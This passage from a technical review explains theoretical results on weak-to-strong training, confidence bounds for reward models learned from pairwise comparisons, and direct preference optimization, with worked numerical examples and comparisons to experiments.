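The teacher must already be good at the target task. Its alignment error (1 minus its alignment) can be at most about 1/√s, so its alignment must be roughly 0.91 or higher when s = 128. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's alignment error will be smaller than the teacher's. The student's proven advantage is that it learns the target direction while keeping features for other tasks, which the teacher never had.

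### When the other features survive

All the student's neurons receive updates, so learning the target task could disturb the others. Awano and Suzuki measure this risk for task k with the ratio

χ = (target neurons × weight of task k in the reward) / (task-k neurons × weight of the target task).

The student's output averages over the neurons in each group, so neurons in larger groups receive smaller updates. If χ is small enough, three terms limit how much alignment a task-k neuron loses: its squared overlap with the target task's subspace, the target neurons' final alignment error, and noise proportional to χ/√s. χ is small enough if task k has many more neurons than the target task, a much smaller weight in the reward, or some combination of the two.

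They contrast this with ordinary supervised fine-tuning of the same network. In their version, the inputs vary equally in all d dimensions and the labels are correct apart from random noise, with no transformation. If another task's direction is similar to the target's, that task's neurons turn towards the target before the target neurons do, and lose their original feature.

Their simulation shows how this can happen. It has 1,024 input dimensions, subspaces of dimension 128, and two tasks whose directions have an alignment of 0.3. The link function is the fourth Hermite polynomial, so under ordinary fine-tuning the pull is proportional to the cube of the alignment. A typical target neuron starts with an alignment of 1/√128, or about 0.09, while a neuron for the other task starts at 0.3. Cubing the ratio of these alignments gives about 39. With 64 neurons for the target task, 512 for the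 other and equal weights, χ is 1/8, so the pull on the other task's neurons is still about five times as strong.

| | Training on transformed weak labels | Ordinary fine-tuning on the target reward |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Target neurons | Those with a suitable start reach an alignment of about 0.95 | Have not yet converged |
| Neurons for the other task | Keep an alignment of about 1.0 with their own direction | Reach an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction |

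A neuron whose alignment with the target direction is 0.8 can have an alignment of at most 0.81 with its original feature's direction, so these neurons have lost some, but not necessarily all, of their original feature.

This comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two methods also differ in where the inputs come from and in whether the algorithm transforms the labels. A fairer test would train on correct labels with the same inputs and the same transformation. Awano and Suzuki address the transformation by pointing out that any method with inputs spread over all d dimensions needs at least about d examples, so their student still needs fewer if s is below d^(2/3). The simulation is slightly outside that range, since s is 128 and d is 1,024, which makes d^(2/3) about 102. They also expect that explicit regularization could prevent the forgetting.

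The theorem's training method also differs from the one in Burns and colleagues' language-model experiments, where students received a fixed set of prompts and untransformed weak labels. The theorem may still explain their finding that training on weak labels made correct answers easier to read with a linear probe. If neurons turn towards the relevant direction, a linear head on top of them can more easily separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

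This proof replaces the frozen representation with a known subspace and a separate group of neurons for each task. Awano and Suzuki cite evidence that language models encode concepts in low-dimensional subspaces and that some tasks depend on particular subsets of neurons. But a transformer's layers feed into one another, and many tasks share them. The Gaussian inputs and polynomial rewards are further simplifications.

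### A student that starts from random weights

Oh and colleagues prove that a student can become more accurate than its teacher without pretraining. Their inputs resemble images with three patches, two with signals about the label and one with noise. A signal is easy if it is a fixed vector for each label, and hard if it can appear as either ν or −ν for the same label.

The teacher is linear, so it gives ν and −ν opposite scores and is right half the time on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student is a two-layer convolutional network with ReLU units, which can use separate filters for ν and −ν. Its first layer is trained from small random weights.

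Some inputs contain both an easy and a hard signal. The teacher labels these correctly because of the easy signal, and the student can then learn the hard signal from the correct labels. Whether it does so depends on the amount of data. When weak labels are scarce, the student fits them all, including the wrong ones, by memorising noise. Its accuracy on new inputs then depends on the ratio

n·q²·‖ν‖⁴ / (σ⁴d),

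where n is the number of weak labels, q is the share of inputs with both kinds of signal, and σ is the strength of the noise. Above one constant, the student's error is close to zero. Below another, it is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs with only hard signals. The teacher's error is about 0.5 times that share, so this lower bound allows some improvement but rules out near-perfect accuracy.

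With abundant data, the student learns the signals before it memorises the noise. If training stops at the right time, the student predicts the true label for every training example, including those the teacher got wrong, and its error on new inputs is near zero.

In simulations, the teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. With 75 weak labels, a ratio of about 0.5, the student did no better than the teacher. With 2,000, a ratio of about 13.5, it did better than the teacher even after fitting all the labels. With 20,000, it was almost perfect early in training but later lost its advantage. Oh and colleagues explain why the advantage might disappear but do not prove it.

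Experiments with pictures of handwritten digits showed a similar pattern. The digits 4 to 9 were darkened to make them hard signals. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000, and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Results varied by several points between runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

This proof does not require a frozen representation or a pretrained start, but it makes detailed assumptions about the data: easy signals must be easier to learn than hard ones, and enough inputs must contain both. Text may have a similar structure, since a passage can contain both an obvious clue and a subtle one. However, the proof also assumes that the signals are fixed, mutually perpendicular vectors in separate patches and that training starts from small random weights, and neither is true of post-training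 on text.

### Comparison with the misfit theorem

Of the four proofs, only the one by Oh and colleagues establishes that the student has lower error than its teacher in a stated range of conditions. A student that makes no errors disagrees with its teacher exactly where the teacher is wrong, so its gain equals the misfit. The proof agrees with the misfit theorem because its student is nearly perfect, and it gives no similar formula for a student that remains partly wrong.

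A developer can estimate the misfit without correct labels, but the conditions in the newer theorems are harder to check. Checking them requires knowing the angle between the student's starting weights and an unknown direction, which neurons serve which task, or how strong the signals are compared with the noise. The four papers prove different guarantees, and the original one has not been proved for a transformer that learns its features.

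Training the output layer along with the features raises another problem, which Awano and Suzuki leave open. Proofs of this kind usually go on to fit the output layer by ridge regression. Because the teacher's labels contain no information about the other tasks, the regression would shrink their output weights to zero, and the student would lose those parts of the reward even though it still had the features for them. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalizing the output layer for moving away from its starting values, similar to the penalty that keeps a language model close to its reference model during reinforcement learning.

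## Reward learning with known features

Reward models usually learn from labels that record only which of two responses a person preferred. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves when such comparisons are enough to find a good policy, assuming the reward is linear in fixed features. Its bound also gives an uncertainty for each estimated reward, which a cautious policy can use to avoid responses whose high scores are based on few relevant comparisons. If fine-tuning changes the reward model's features, that uncertainty can shrink even when no comparisons have been added.

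### From comparisons to a confidence bound

The Bradley–Terry model links rewards to choices. For a prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response a₁ to response a₀ is

σ(r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

A response with a reward higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a reward higher by 3 wins 95%. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities, so comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

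Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is r(x, a) = ⟨θ\*, φ(x, a)⟩, where the feature map φ is known and has d entries. For a language model, φ is typically the pretrained network without its last layer. The estimate θ̂ is the vector that makes the observed choices most probable.

Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison, and let Σ be the average of zzᵀ over all n comparisons. This covariance matrix records how much the compared responses differ in each direction of feature space. If Σ is invertible, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

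‖θ̂ − θ\*‖_Σ ≤ ρ, where ρ = C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here C is a constant and ‖u‖_Σ means √(uᵀΣu). The left-hand side squared is the mean squared error of the estimated reward gap over the compared pairs. γ reflects how informative a comparison is when one response is much better and nearly always wins. If no reward gap exceeds 1, 1/γ is about 5; if gaps can reach 5, it is about 150.

The proof relies on the reward being linear, which makes the training loss convex in θ, with curvature of at least γΣ. Since θ̂ fits the data at least as well as θ\*, it can be far from θ\* only if the loss has a large gradient at θ\*. That gradient comes entirely from noise in people's choices. Its squared size relative to Σ is about d/n, because d fixed features can fit only a fraction of about d/n of the noise in n independent labels.

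The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound for a single response. Choose a reference feature vector φ_ref and let u = φ(x, a) − φ_ref. The error in the response's estimated reward, relative to the reference, is at most

ρ·√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u).

The square root is the response's uncertainty factor, which is large when the response differs from the reference in a direction that few comparisons cover. The choice of reference matters because comparisons provide information only about differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

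### Why the highest estimated reward can be a bad choice

A greedy policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which this policy fails no matter how much data there is. All but one of the n comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, and the last is between a₂ and a₃. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), so a₃ should beat a₂, but a₂ has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison.

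The table shows the results when a₂ wins, with n = 10,000, a₃ as the reference and, for illustration, ρ = 0.02. The estimates assume that the comparisons between a₁ and a₂ have determined the second weight. The first weight is estimated from only one comparison, and only the proof's limit on the size of θ keeps that estimate from growing further.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Uncertainty factor | Lower bound |
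|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 100 | −0.54 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | 100 | −0.64 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.08 |

The greedy policy picks a₁ and loses 1.0 compared with the best response, a₄. Collecting more comparisons of a₁ with a₂ doesn't help, because still only one comparison gives information about the first weight. For large n the average loss is about 0.27, and Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1.

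A pessimistic policy instead maximises the lower bound, the estimated reward minus ρ times the uncertainty factor. In the table, it picks a₄. As n grows, ρ shrinks like 1/√n, but the uncertainty factors of a₁ and a₂ grow like √n, so their penalties stay about the same size. In simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons, the estimate of θ converged in the Σ norm for both policies, but only the pessimistic policy's loss went to zero.

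If the confidence bound holds, no policy's lower bound exceeds its true value. The pessimistic policy therefore does at least as well as its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best policy's lower bound. The best policy's lower bound is below its true value by at most 2ρ times its uncertainty factor, computed from its average features, so the pessimistic policy falls short of the best policy by at most that amount. The data therefore has to cover the responses of a good policy, but not everything else. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for some feature maps, no method can improve on this result by more than a constant factor.

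In practice, developers rarely compute this lower bound. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy as a substitute, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data covers. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a closer match, penalising a response by its distance from an average feature vector, scaled by a covariance computed from a supervised fine-tuned model's responses. This distance measures how typical a response is, not how precisely its reward can be estimated from human comparisons.

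### Where the proof needs fixed features

The policy and the reward model are usually separate networks, so fully fine-tuning the policy doesn't affect φ. Zhu and colleagues write that they keep φ fixed to simplify the analysis, so their theorem doesn't cover cases where developers fine-tune φ along with the rest of the reward model, as OpenAI could in InstructGPT, their example system.

A linear head can learn the true reward only if the fixed features can express it. If φ gives two responses the same features, every linear head gives them the same reward, however many comparisons it is trained on. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) warn in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a poor representation can bias the estimated rewards and harm the policy. Fine-tuning can correct φ by separating such responses, but it can also merge responses that were separate before.

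As in the least-squares bound for probes, d limits overfitting only if φ was chosen without using these labels. A single feature fixed in advance can fit about 1/n of the noise in n labels. If training constructs the feature from the labels, the feature may fit nearly all the noise, even though d is still 1. Even for a probe, the bound is weak at the scale of a language model. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and reward gaps of at most 1, it limits the typical error in a gap to about the constant C. If C is 1, this is no tighter than the limit already assumed for the gaps themselves.

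Coverage also depends on φ, because Σ and the uncertainty factors are computed from it. Suppose there are two features, and half the compared pairs differ by (1, 0.1) while the other half differ by (1, −0.1). Then Σ = diag(1, 0.01). With the origin as the reference, response A with features (1, 0) has an uncertainty factor of 1, and response B with features (0, 1) has a factor of √(1/0.01) = 10. If training moves B's features to (1, 0), B's factor falls to 1 without any new comparisons involving B.

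Recomputing the covariance does not reveal the problem. If training maps the whole second direction onto the first, the compared pairs differ by 1.1 or 0.9 along a single axis. The covariance along that axis is 1.01, and B's uncertainty factor is 0.995.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose the true weights are (1, −1), so A's reward is 1 and B's is −1. After the merge, the best-fitting head has a weight of about 0.98, so the reward model gives B a score of about 0.98 instead of −1. With 100 comparisons and all constants ignored, ρ is about 0.14, so B's stated uncertainty has fallen from 1.4 to 0.14 while its actual error is nearly 2. The labels do little to prevent this, because the merged model's expected log-likelihood over all 100 comparisons is only about 0.4 lower than that of the true rewards.

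If B deserved the same reward as A, the merge would have been correct, the model would have generalised well, and its lower uncertainty would be justified. The formula gives the same result whether or not the merge is correct, so it is no longer a confidence bound once training has used the labels to change φ.

This also affects which comparisons to collect. Liu and colleagues select the comparisons and annotators that most reduce the volume of the confidence region for θ, and prove that with T labels the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. Their method would give high priority to comparisons involving B before the merge but very little afterwards, even though B's score is now wrong. They write that their theory applies most directly to a linear head on a fixed representation.

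### A bound for nonlinear rewards

Zhu and colleagues also prove a bound for rewards that are nonlinear in the trainable weights, which in principle covers a fully fine-tuned reward model. The covariance Σ then comes from the gradients of the reward, the tangent features, and d counts all the weights. Inside the square root there is an additional term,

(α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)·B²,

where α₁ limits the size of the gradient, α₂ limits how quickly it changes as the weights move, and B limits the size of the weight vector. For a linear reward α₂ is zero and the term vanishes. Otherwise it remains however many comparisons people make. For example, if rewards lie between −1 and 1, α₁ = B = 1 and α₂ = 0.01, the term alone contributes about 0.32 to the bound, before multiplying by C. Removing it is an open problem, according to Zhu and colleagues, as is finding a valid confidence bound when φ changes slowly.

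In practice, a developer also cannot compute Σ, because its gradients are taken at the true weights, which nobody knows. The developer would have to use the gradients at the estimated weights instead and show that the two sets of gradients are close, which again requires training to be nearly lazy.

With unlimited comparisons, the true reward function minimises the expected loss even if it is nonlinear in the weights. But a function that agrees with it on every compared pair also minimises the loss, even if the two differ elsewhere, and gradient descent may not find any minimiser.

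### A dimension-free bound with fixed features

Recent work has weakened the dependence on d while keeping φ fixed. Earlier consistency results require data that covers every direction in feature space, and Li and colleagues argue that language-model data rarely does. In their setup, the learner sees the true rewards for n training prompts instead of estimating them from comparisons. The policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp⟨θ, φ(x, a)⟩ and rescales them to sum to 1.

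If the features of every possible response lie within a distance of order 1/n of the subspace that the training prompts cover, the policy's loss is of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors, with no factor of d. Directions outside the subspace barely affect the loss because the features of every response have only a small component along them.

A direction counts as reached even if the features barely vary along it, but the constant in the bound is then large because it includes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance divided by the square of the smallest positive one. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, this ratio is 10,000, and the leading term of the bound grows with its square root, 100. The analysis also requires the responses to each prompt to have linearly independent features, which limits a prompt to d possible responses. A language model with 4,096 features can produce far more than 4,096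 responses to almost any prompt.

The proof relies on the gradient of the training objective being V(θ)·(θ\* − θ), where V(θ) is the covariance of the features under the current policy. Where this gradient is zero, θ can differ from θ\* only in directions that don't affect the training prompts, so every stationary point does equally well on them. If φ also had trainable weights, the gradient would have further components and this argument would not apply.

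Li and colleagues extend the result to gradient methods, but keeping the 1/√n rate takes n² steps with ordinary gradient ascent and n⁴ with the stochastic version. For 1,000 prompts, the stochastic version needs a trillion steps. They caution that applying their guarantees in safety-critical areas without allowing for a misspecified reward could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

### Coverage without features

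Another approach measures coverage by the probabilities of responses, so no feature map appears in the bound. Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove such guarantees for learning from a fixed set of comparisons, using a general class of reward functions instead of linear ones. Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that these guarantees depend on a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the data covers the target policy.

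Pessimism is harder to implement when the reward isn't linear. The policy has to maximise its worst-case reward over every function in the class that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. For a linear reward, the worst case has the formula given above. For a neural network, finding it requires a non-convex search, which can miss the worst function. If it does, the supposed lower bound is too high and the guarantee no longer follows. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and list several heuristic substitutes.

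Tang and colleagues avoid this search by taking the reward model's accuracy as given, as Fluri and colleagues did. Let L be its mean squared error on the distribution that supplied its training data. They prove that replacing the true reward with the learned one changes a policy's expected reward by at most

√(1 + χ²)·√L.

The quantity 1 + χ² is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. The proof reweights the policy's responses to match the training data and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The result doesn't depend on how the reward model was trained, so it holds unchanged under full fine-tuning.

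Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the training data and half of the policy's output. Then 1 + χ² is about 250, and its square root is about 16. If the reward model's root-mean-square error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.79. The bound is much looser for long responses because the ratios multiply across tokens. If each token multiplies the average squared ratio by 1.01, then 1 + χ² is about 21,000 for a response of 1,000 tokens. The bound is then about 7, which is uninformative because rewards cannot exceed 1.

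The results of Li and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues can be much tighter than a density-ratio bound because a comparison of two responses also provides evidence about others with similar features. A density ratio is computed separately for each response, so the bound is unaffected by changes in φ, but it also can't use the similarities that let a reward model generalise. L also measures error against the true reward, which Tang and colleagues say is typically not directly observable from preference labels.

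### Learning the features first and then freezing them

Higuchi and colleagues do analyse how a reward model learns its features. Their true reward follows a single-index model, like those in the previous section, and the learner receives noisy numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Training weights each example by e^(y/β₁), where y is the observed reward and β₁ is a temperature, so examples with higher rewards count more. A constant fraction of the first layer's neurons then learn the hidden direction, provided β₁ is above a threshold that doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions. If β₁ were too low, training would concentrate on a few high-reward examples before the features are reliable.

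They then freeze the first layer and fit the output layer by ridge regression on new examples. The resulting policy multiplies the reference probabilities by e^(r/β₂), where r is the learned reward, so a lower β₂ favours high-scoring responses more strongly but also makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the learned reward. If the true reward has an ordinary quadratic peak, halving β₂ multiplies the sample-size term in their bound by about 2.6. That term shrinks as the fourth root of the number of examples, so offsetting the increase requires about 45 times as many examples.

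This calculation leaves out a coverage factor, which measures how well the weighted training data covers the policies between the target policy and the learned one. This factor can also change with β₂. Learning the right direction therefore doesn't remove the need for coverage. The bound is also looser when the weights come from an earlier, imperfect reward model instead of the observed rewards. In that case, if the frozen neurons span 20 directions, halving β₂ can multiply the sample-size term by as much as 64.

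Fitting the head on new examples after the freeze removes one problem with fine-tuned features. Those labels played no part in choosing φ, so the number of features again limits how much noise the head can fit. A developer could do the same with human comparisons by fine-tuning the reward model on one set and fitting the head and its covariance on another. But the true reward still has to be linear in the features that training produced. In the example with responses A and B, new comparisons would not help, because their features are merged and no head could give them different scores. Higuchi and colleagues' proof that the learned features become good enough depends on the simple form of the hidden reward.

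### Frozen and fine-tuned reward models in practice

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Two use the last-layer features of a frozen model. The first, a Bayesian linear head, computes almost the same uncertainty factor as Zhu and colleagues' formula. The second trains several small neural networks and measures how much their scores disagree. The other two methods change the underlying model. One trains an ensemble of LoRA adapters, and the other fine-tunes a language model with DPO and randomly drops features when scoring a response.

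The researchers trained the heads and adapters on datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Their main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. No method was best in every case, and the results depended heavily on the starting model.

With general-purpose Qwen 3 models, the two frozen-feature methods did worse than the two that changed the features. The frozen-feature methods improved significantly with Skywork models, which other researchers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian linear head then had the best score in most settings, though it trailed the ensemble of small networks on one training dataset. Last-layer uncertainty thus worked best on features that had been extensively trained and then frozen. This resembles the two-stage procedure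 that Higuchi and colleagues analyse, but there is no proof that the true reward is linear in the Skywork models' features.

The stated bounds were well calibrated on average for the two Qwen models that the researchers examined in detail, which is a weaker property than the confidence bound has in theory. The measure doesn't penalise wide intervals, and because it groups many comparisons together, the average can hide a few overconfident scores. Training may push a policy towards exactly the responses with those scores, but *RewardUQ* doesn't test the uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, says more generally that a reward model has to be reliable in the regions that optimisation will steer the policy towards.

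A reward model can be more accurate on a benchmark and still be worse at choosing among outputs from the same policy. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a linear head on frozen vision-language features made a strong reward model, but higher accuracy on preference pairs did not always lead to better choices among several captions from the same policy. Retraining on the policy's own verified outputs improved those choices and lowered the benchmark score. A coverage bound would lead one to expect these results, which occurred with frozen features.

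Experiments that freeze only part of a reward model have mixed results. *GRAM* (2025) reports that freezing some parameters raised an 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score by 2.6 points but brought no similar gain at 3 billion parameters. Freezing also reduced accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. The researchers suspect that it matters which parameters are frozen. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) assumes fixed hidden representations in its theory but trains every parameter in its experiments. It finds that the theory's qualitative predictions about how reward models generalise still hold, but it doesn't test a numerical confidence bound.

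Some developers may freeze the features to save computation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates only the reward model's head while the policy trains, because updating the whole model would take too much computation. The features stay fixed during that phase, so a covariance computed from them still describes the same features after each update. However, the policy keeps producing new responses, and the head's scores for them are reliable only where the frozen features are adequate and the new training data covers those responses.

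## Direct preference optimization with fixed or freely moving hidden states

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Its usual justification is a proof that it finds the same policy as reward-based training. The proof assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses, and features don't appear in it. To say more about what DPO learns, researchers have to describe the network, and they have simplified it in opposite ways. Some fix the hidden states, which are the features a language model computes at each position in a text, while others let every hidden state move independently.

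### The loss and its equivalence to reward-based training

Reward-based training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where r is the reward, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. If π can be any distribution, the solution is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

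r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

In the Bradley–Terry model only the difference between two rewards matters, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the trained model π_θ in place of π\* gives the DPO loss for a comparison in which a person preferred y⁺ to y⁻:

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_θ(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))).

The quantity β log(π_θ/π_ref) is the model's implicit reward, and the difference inside σ is the reward margin.

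*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that the two methods can give different policies once anything restricts the policy, such as a limited architecture, weight decay or early stopping. In a simulation with three possible responses, the methods agreed without weight decay and differed more as weight decay increased.

Developers can't easily avoid such restrictions. Some public datasets have only one label per prompt, and the loss then keeps falling as the margin grows. Hu and colleagues show that the minimiser of this loss ignores the reference model for any value of β. Early stopping keeps the model near the reference but violates the condition for equivalence.

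*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different condition, on the reference model. The optimal policy's log-odds of y⁺ over y⁻ are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by β. If the reference log-odds are −3, the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, the optimal log-odds are −1, so the optimal policy still favours the worse response. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal policy never favours the worse response for any pair in the data.

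The derivation above doesn't need that condition, though. With an unrestricted policy and enough labels to reveal the true preference probabilities, the DPO loss is also lowest at −1, so both methods rank the pair wrongly in the same way. The condition determines whether their shared solution matches people's preferences, and it doesn't depend on whether hidden states move.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

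*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes how DPO with a restricted policy picks, from the implicit rewards the policy can express, the one whose predicted preferences are closest to people's, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the true reward is among them, the equivalence holds. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

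In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has one trainable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that reward gap and sets θ to about 1/β. With β = 10, the probability of the second response, which is the best, falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the expected reward falls from 1 to 0.97. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't prevent this. Maximising the true reward with the same KL penalty would move θ to about −0.05 and raise the expected reward to 1.02.

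*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reaches the same general conclusion. When the policy class is too small, reward-based training still finds the best policy in the class, but DPO may not, even with new comparisons collected during training.

The failure in the example is caused by a fixed feature. The policy is log-linear in a single feature with values 1, −1 and 0. If training could change these values to 1, 2 and 0, DPO would recover the true reward. Full fine-tuning can therefore bring DPO closer to the equivalence, but can't guarantee it, because a language model has far fewer weights than possible responses and can't set each probability separately. For general policies, Gopalan and colleagues linearise the log-probabilities around the reference model. This approximation is accurate when β is large enough to keep the policy close to that model, so their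 analysis applies to the lazy regime.

### Sample sizes for log-linear policies

In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) calculate how many comparisons reward-based training and DPO each need. They assume that the reward is linear in d_R fixed features and that the policy is log-linear in d_P fixed features ψ, with π_θ(y|x) proportional to exp(θ·ψ(x, y)). If the true reward and the optimal policy both satisfy these assumptions, n comparisons bring reward-based training within about √(d_R/n) of the best regularised objective, and DPO within about d_P/(βn). Both bounds also include factors for data coverage. Setting β to about √(d_P/n) gives DPO a bound of order √(d_P/n), which is about 0.2 for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so this bound could be informative.

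The proof for DPO uses log-linearity twice. First, log π\* is the sum of log π_ref, r/β and a normalising term. If the first two are linear in ψ, so is their sum, and the optimal policy is in the log-linear class. Second, the reward margin is linear in θ, which makes DPO a logistic regression with a convex loss. This second property would be lost if ψ were trained too.

Training only the output layer of a language model, with its hidden states frozen, gives a log-linear policy if every response is a single token. In a longer response, each token's probability has its own normalising sum, which depends on the output weights and the preceding tokens. These sums don't cancel between two different responses, so the margin is not linear in the weights and the loss need not be convex. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary DPO on long responses, even when the hidden states are frozen.

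Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that is not linear in the features. Reward-based training then has an extra error that more data cannot remove, while DPO can shrink its extra error by lowering β as the dataset grows. The seemingly opposite result of Gopalan and colleagues comes from an example in which the policy, rather than the reward model, is too simple. Nika and colleagues leave experimental tests of their theory to future work.

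### Reward margins when only the output layer trains

Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, follow the reward margins during training instead of analysing the final minimiser. Their theorem trains only the output layer, with one-token responses. The margin r_j of example j then grows at a rate proportional to

Σᵢ σ(−rᵢ) · cᵢⱼ · ⟨g(xᵢ), g(xⱼ)⟩,

where cᵢⱼ measures how far examples i and j share the same preferred and rejected tokens. Because the features g are frozen, the inner products never change, and only the factors σ(−rᵢ) vary during training. This makes it possible to bound every margin from above and below. If g could change, the inner products would change too, and the rate would include further terms from the lower layers.

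The data consists of K values, such as risk aversion, with Q examples that fit each value and Q that oppose it. The features form tight clusters, and each value has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. At a particular stopping time, every training margin is between 0.03 and 1.1, and the error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

2KQ²e^(−Q/45).

With ten values, this bound is about 75 for Q = 500, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1, but it falls to 0.004 for Q = 1,000. However, the theorem holds only with a certain probability. In the simplified version in the paper's main text, the lower limit on that probability is negative for ten values until Q reaches roughly 160,000, so at Q = 1,000 that version guarantees nothing, even for a frozen network.

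Im and Li used the DPO loss to train either the last layer or all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. They used Anthropic's Persona dataset, where the task is to agree or disagree with statements typical of a personality or viewpoint. Margins grew more slowly as the number of personas rose from 1 to 16, on both training and test statements and with both kinds of training. With full fine-tuning, a linear fit of test error against the number of personas had an R² of 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.95 for Mistral-7B and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

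These results confirm the predicted trend but don't test the numerical bound. The theorem's upper and lower limits on how fast the margins grow differ by a factor of 40, so very different growth rates would satisfy it. There is also a simpler reason to expect the trend, whether or not the hidden states move. If K values appear equally often, each supplies only 1/K of the average gradient, so its margins grow more slowly unless training on one value also increases the margins of the others. The agreement suggests that training on one persona did little to increase the others' margins, but it isn't evidence that the features stayed fixed.

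### Explicit and implicit rewards

A language model can score responses in two ways. An explicit reward model puts a linear head on the hidden state at the end of the response, and an implicit one uses β log(π_θ/π_ref). *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* explains why explicit reward models often generalise better, with theorems that assume the hidden states are fixed.

For one-token responses, the main theorem predicts that an implicit reward model will be exactly 50% accurate on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training. The loss gradient changes only the output weights of the preferred and rejected tokens. Two unseen tokens keep their initial scores, so their implicit rewards change by the same amount and stay tied. An explicit reward model uses the same head for every response, so it can rank new responses correctly if their hidden states separate good from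 bad in the same direction as in the training data.

The exact figure of 50% depends on the hidden states being fixed. If training moves a prompt's hidden state, it changes the scores of all tokens, including unseen ones, and breaks the tie. In their experiments, the researchers fully fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer responses that agreed with Persona statements over responses that disagreed. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were 100% accurate and the implicit ones about 2%.

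The theory correctly predicted that implicit models would do worse, but 2% is far below 50%, because the models consistently chose the wrong paraphrase. Moving hidden states may not be the only reason, since even the fixed-feature equations allow training on responses of several tokens to lower the reward of a paraphrase when it raises the reward of the original.

The researchers also trained reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on general chat data or on mathematics:

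| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

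Explicit models did better when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't explain the implicit models' ten-point lead on mathematics and code after chat training. The researchers say that letting the hidden states move adds architecture-dependent terms to the equations, and that the experiments indicate these terms don't cancel the effect of wording. That conclusion is reasonable for paraphrases, but it doesn't show that the extra terms are small.

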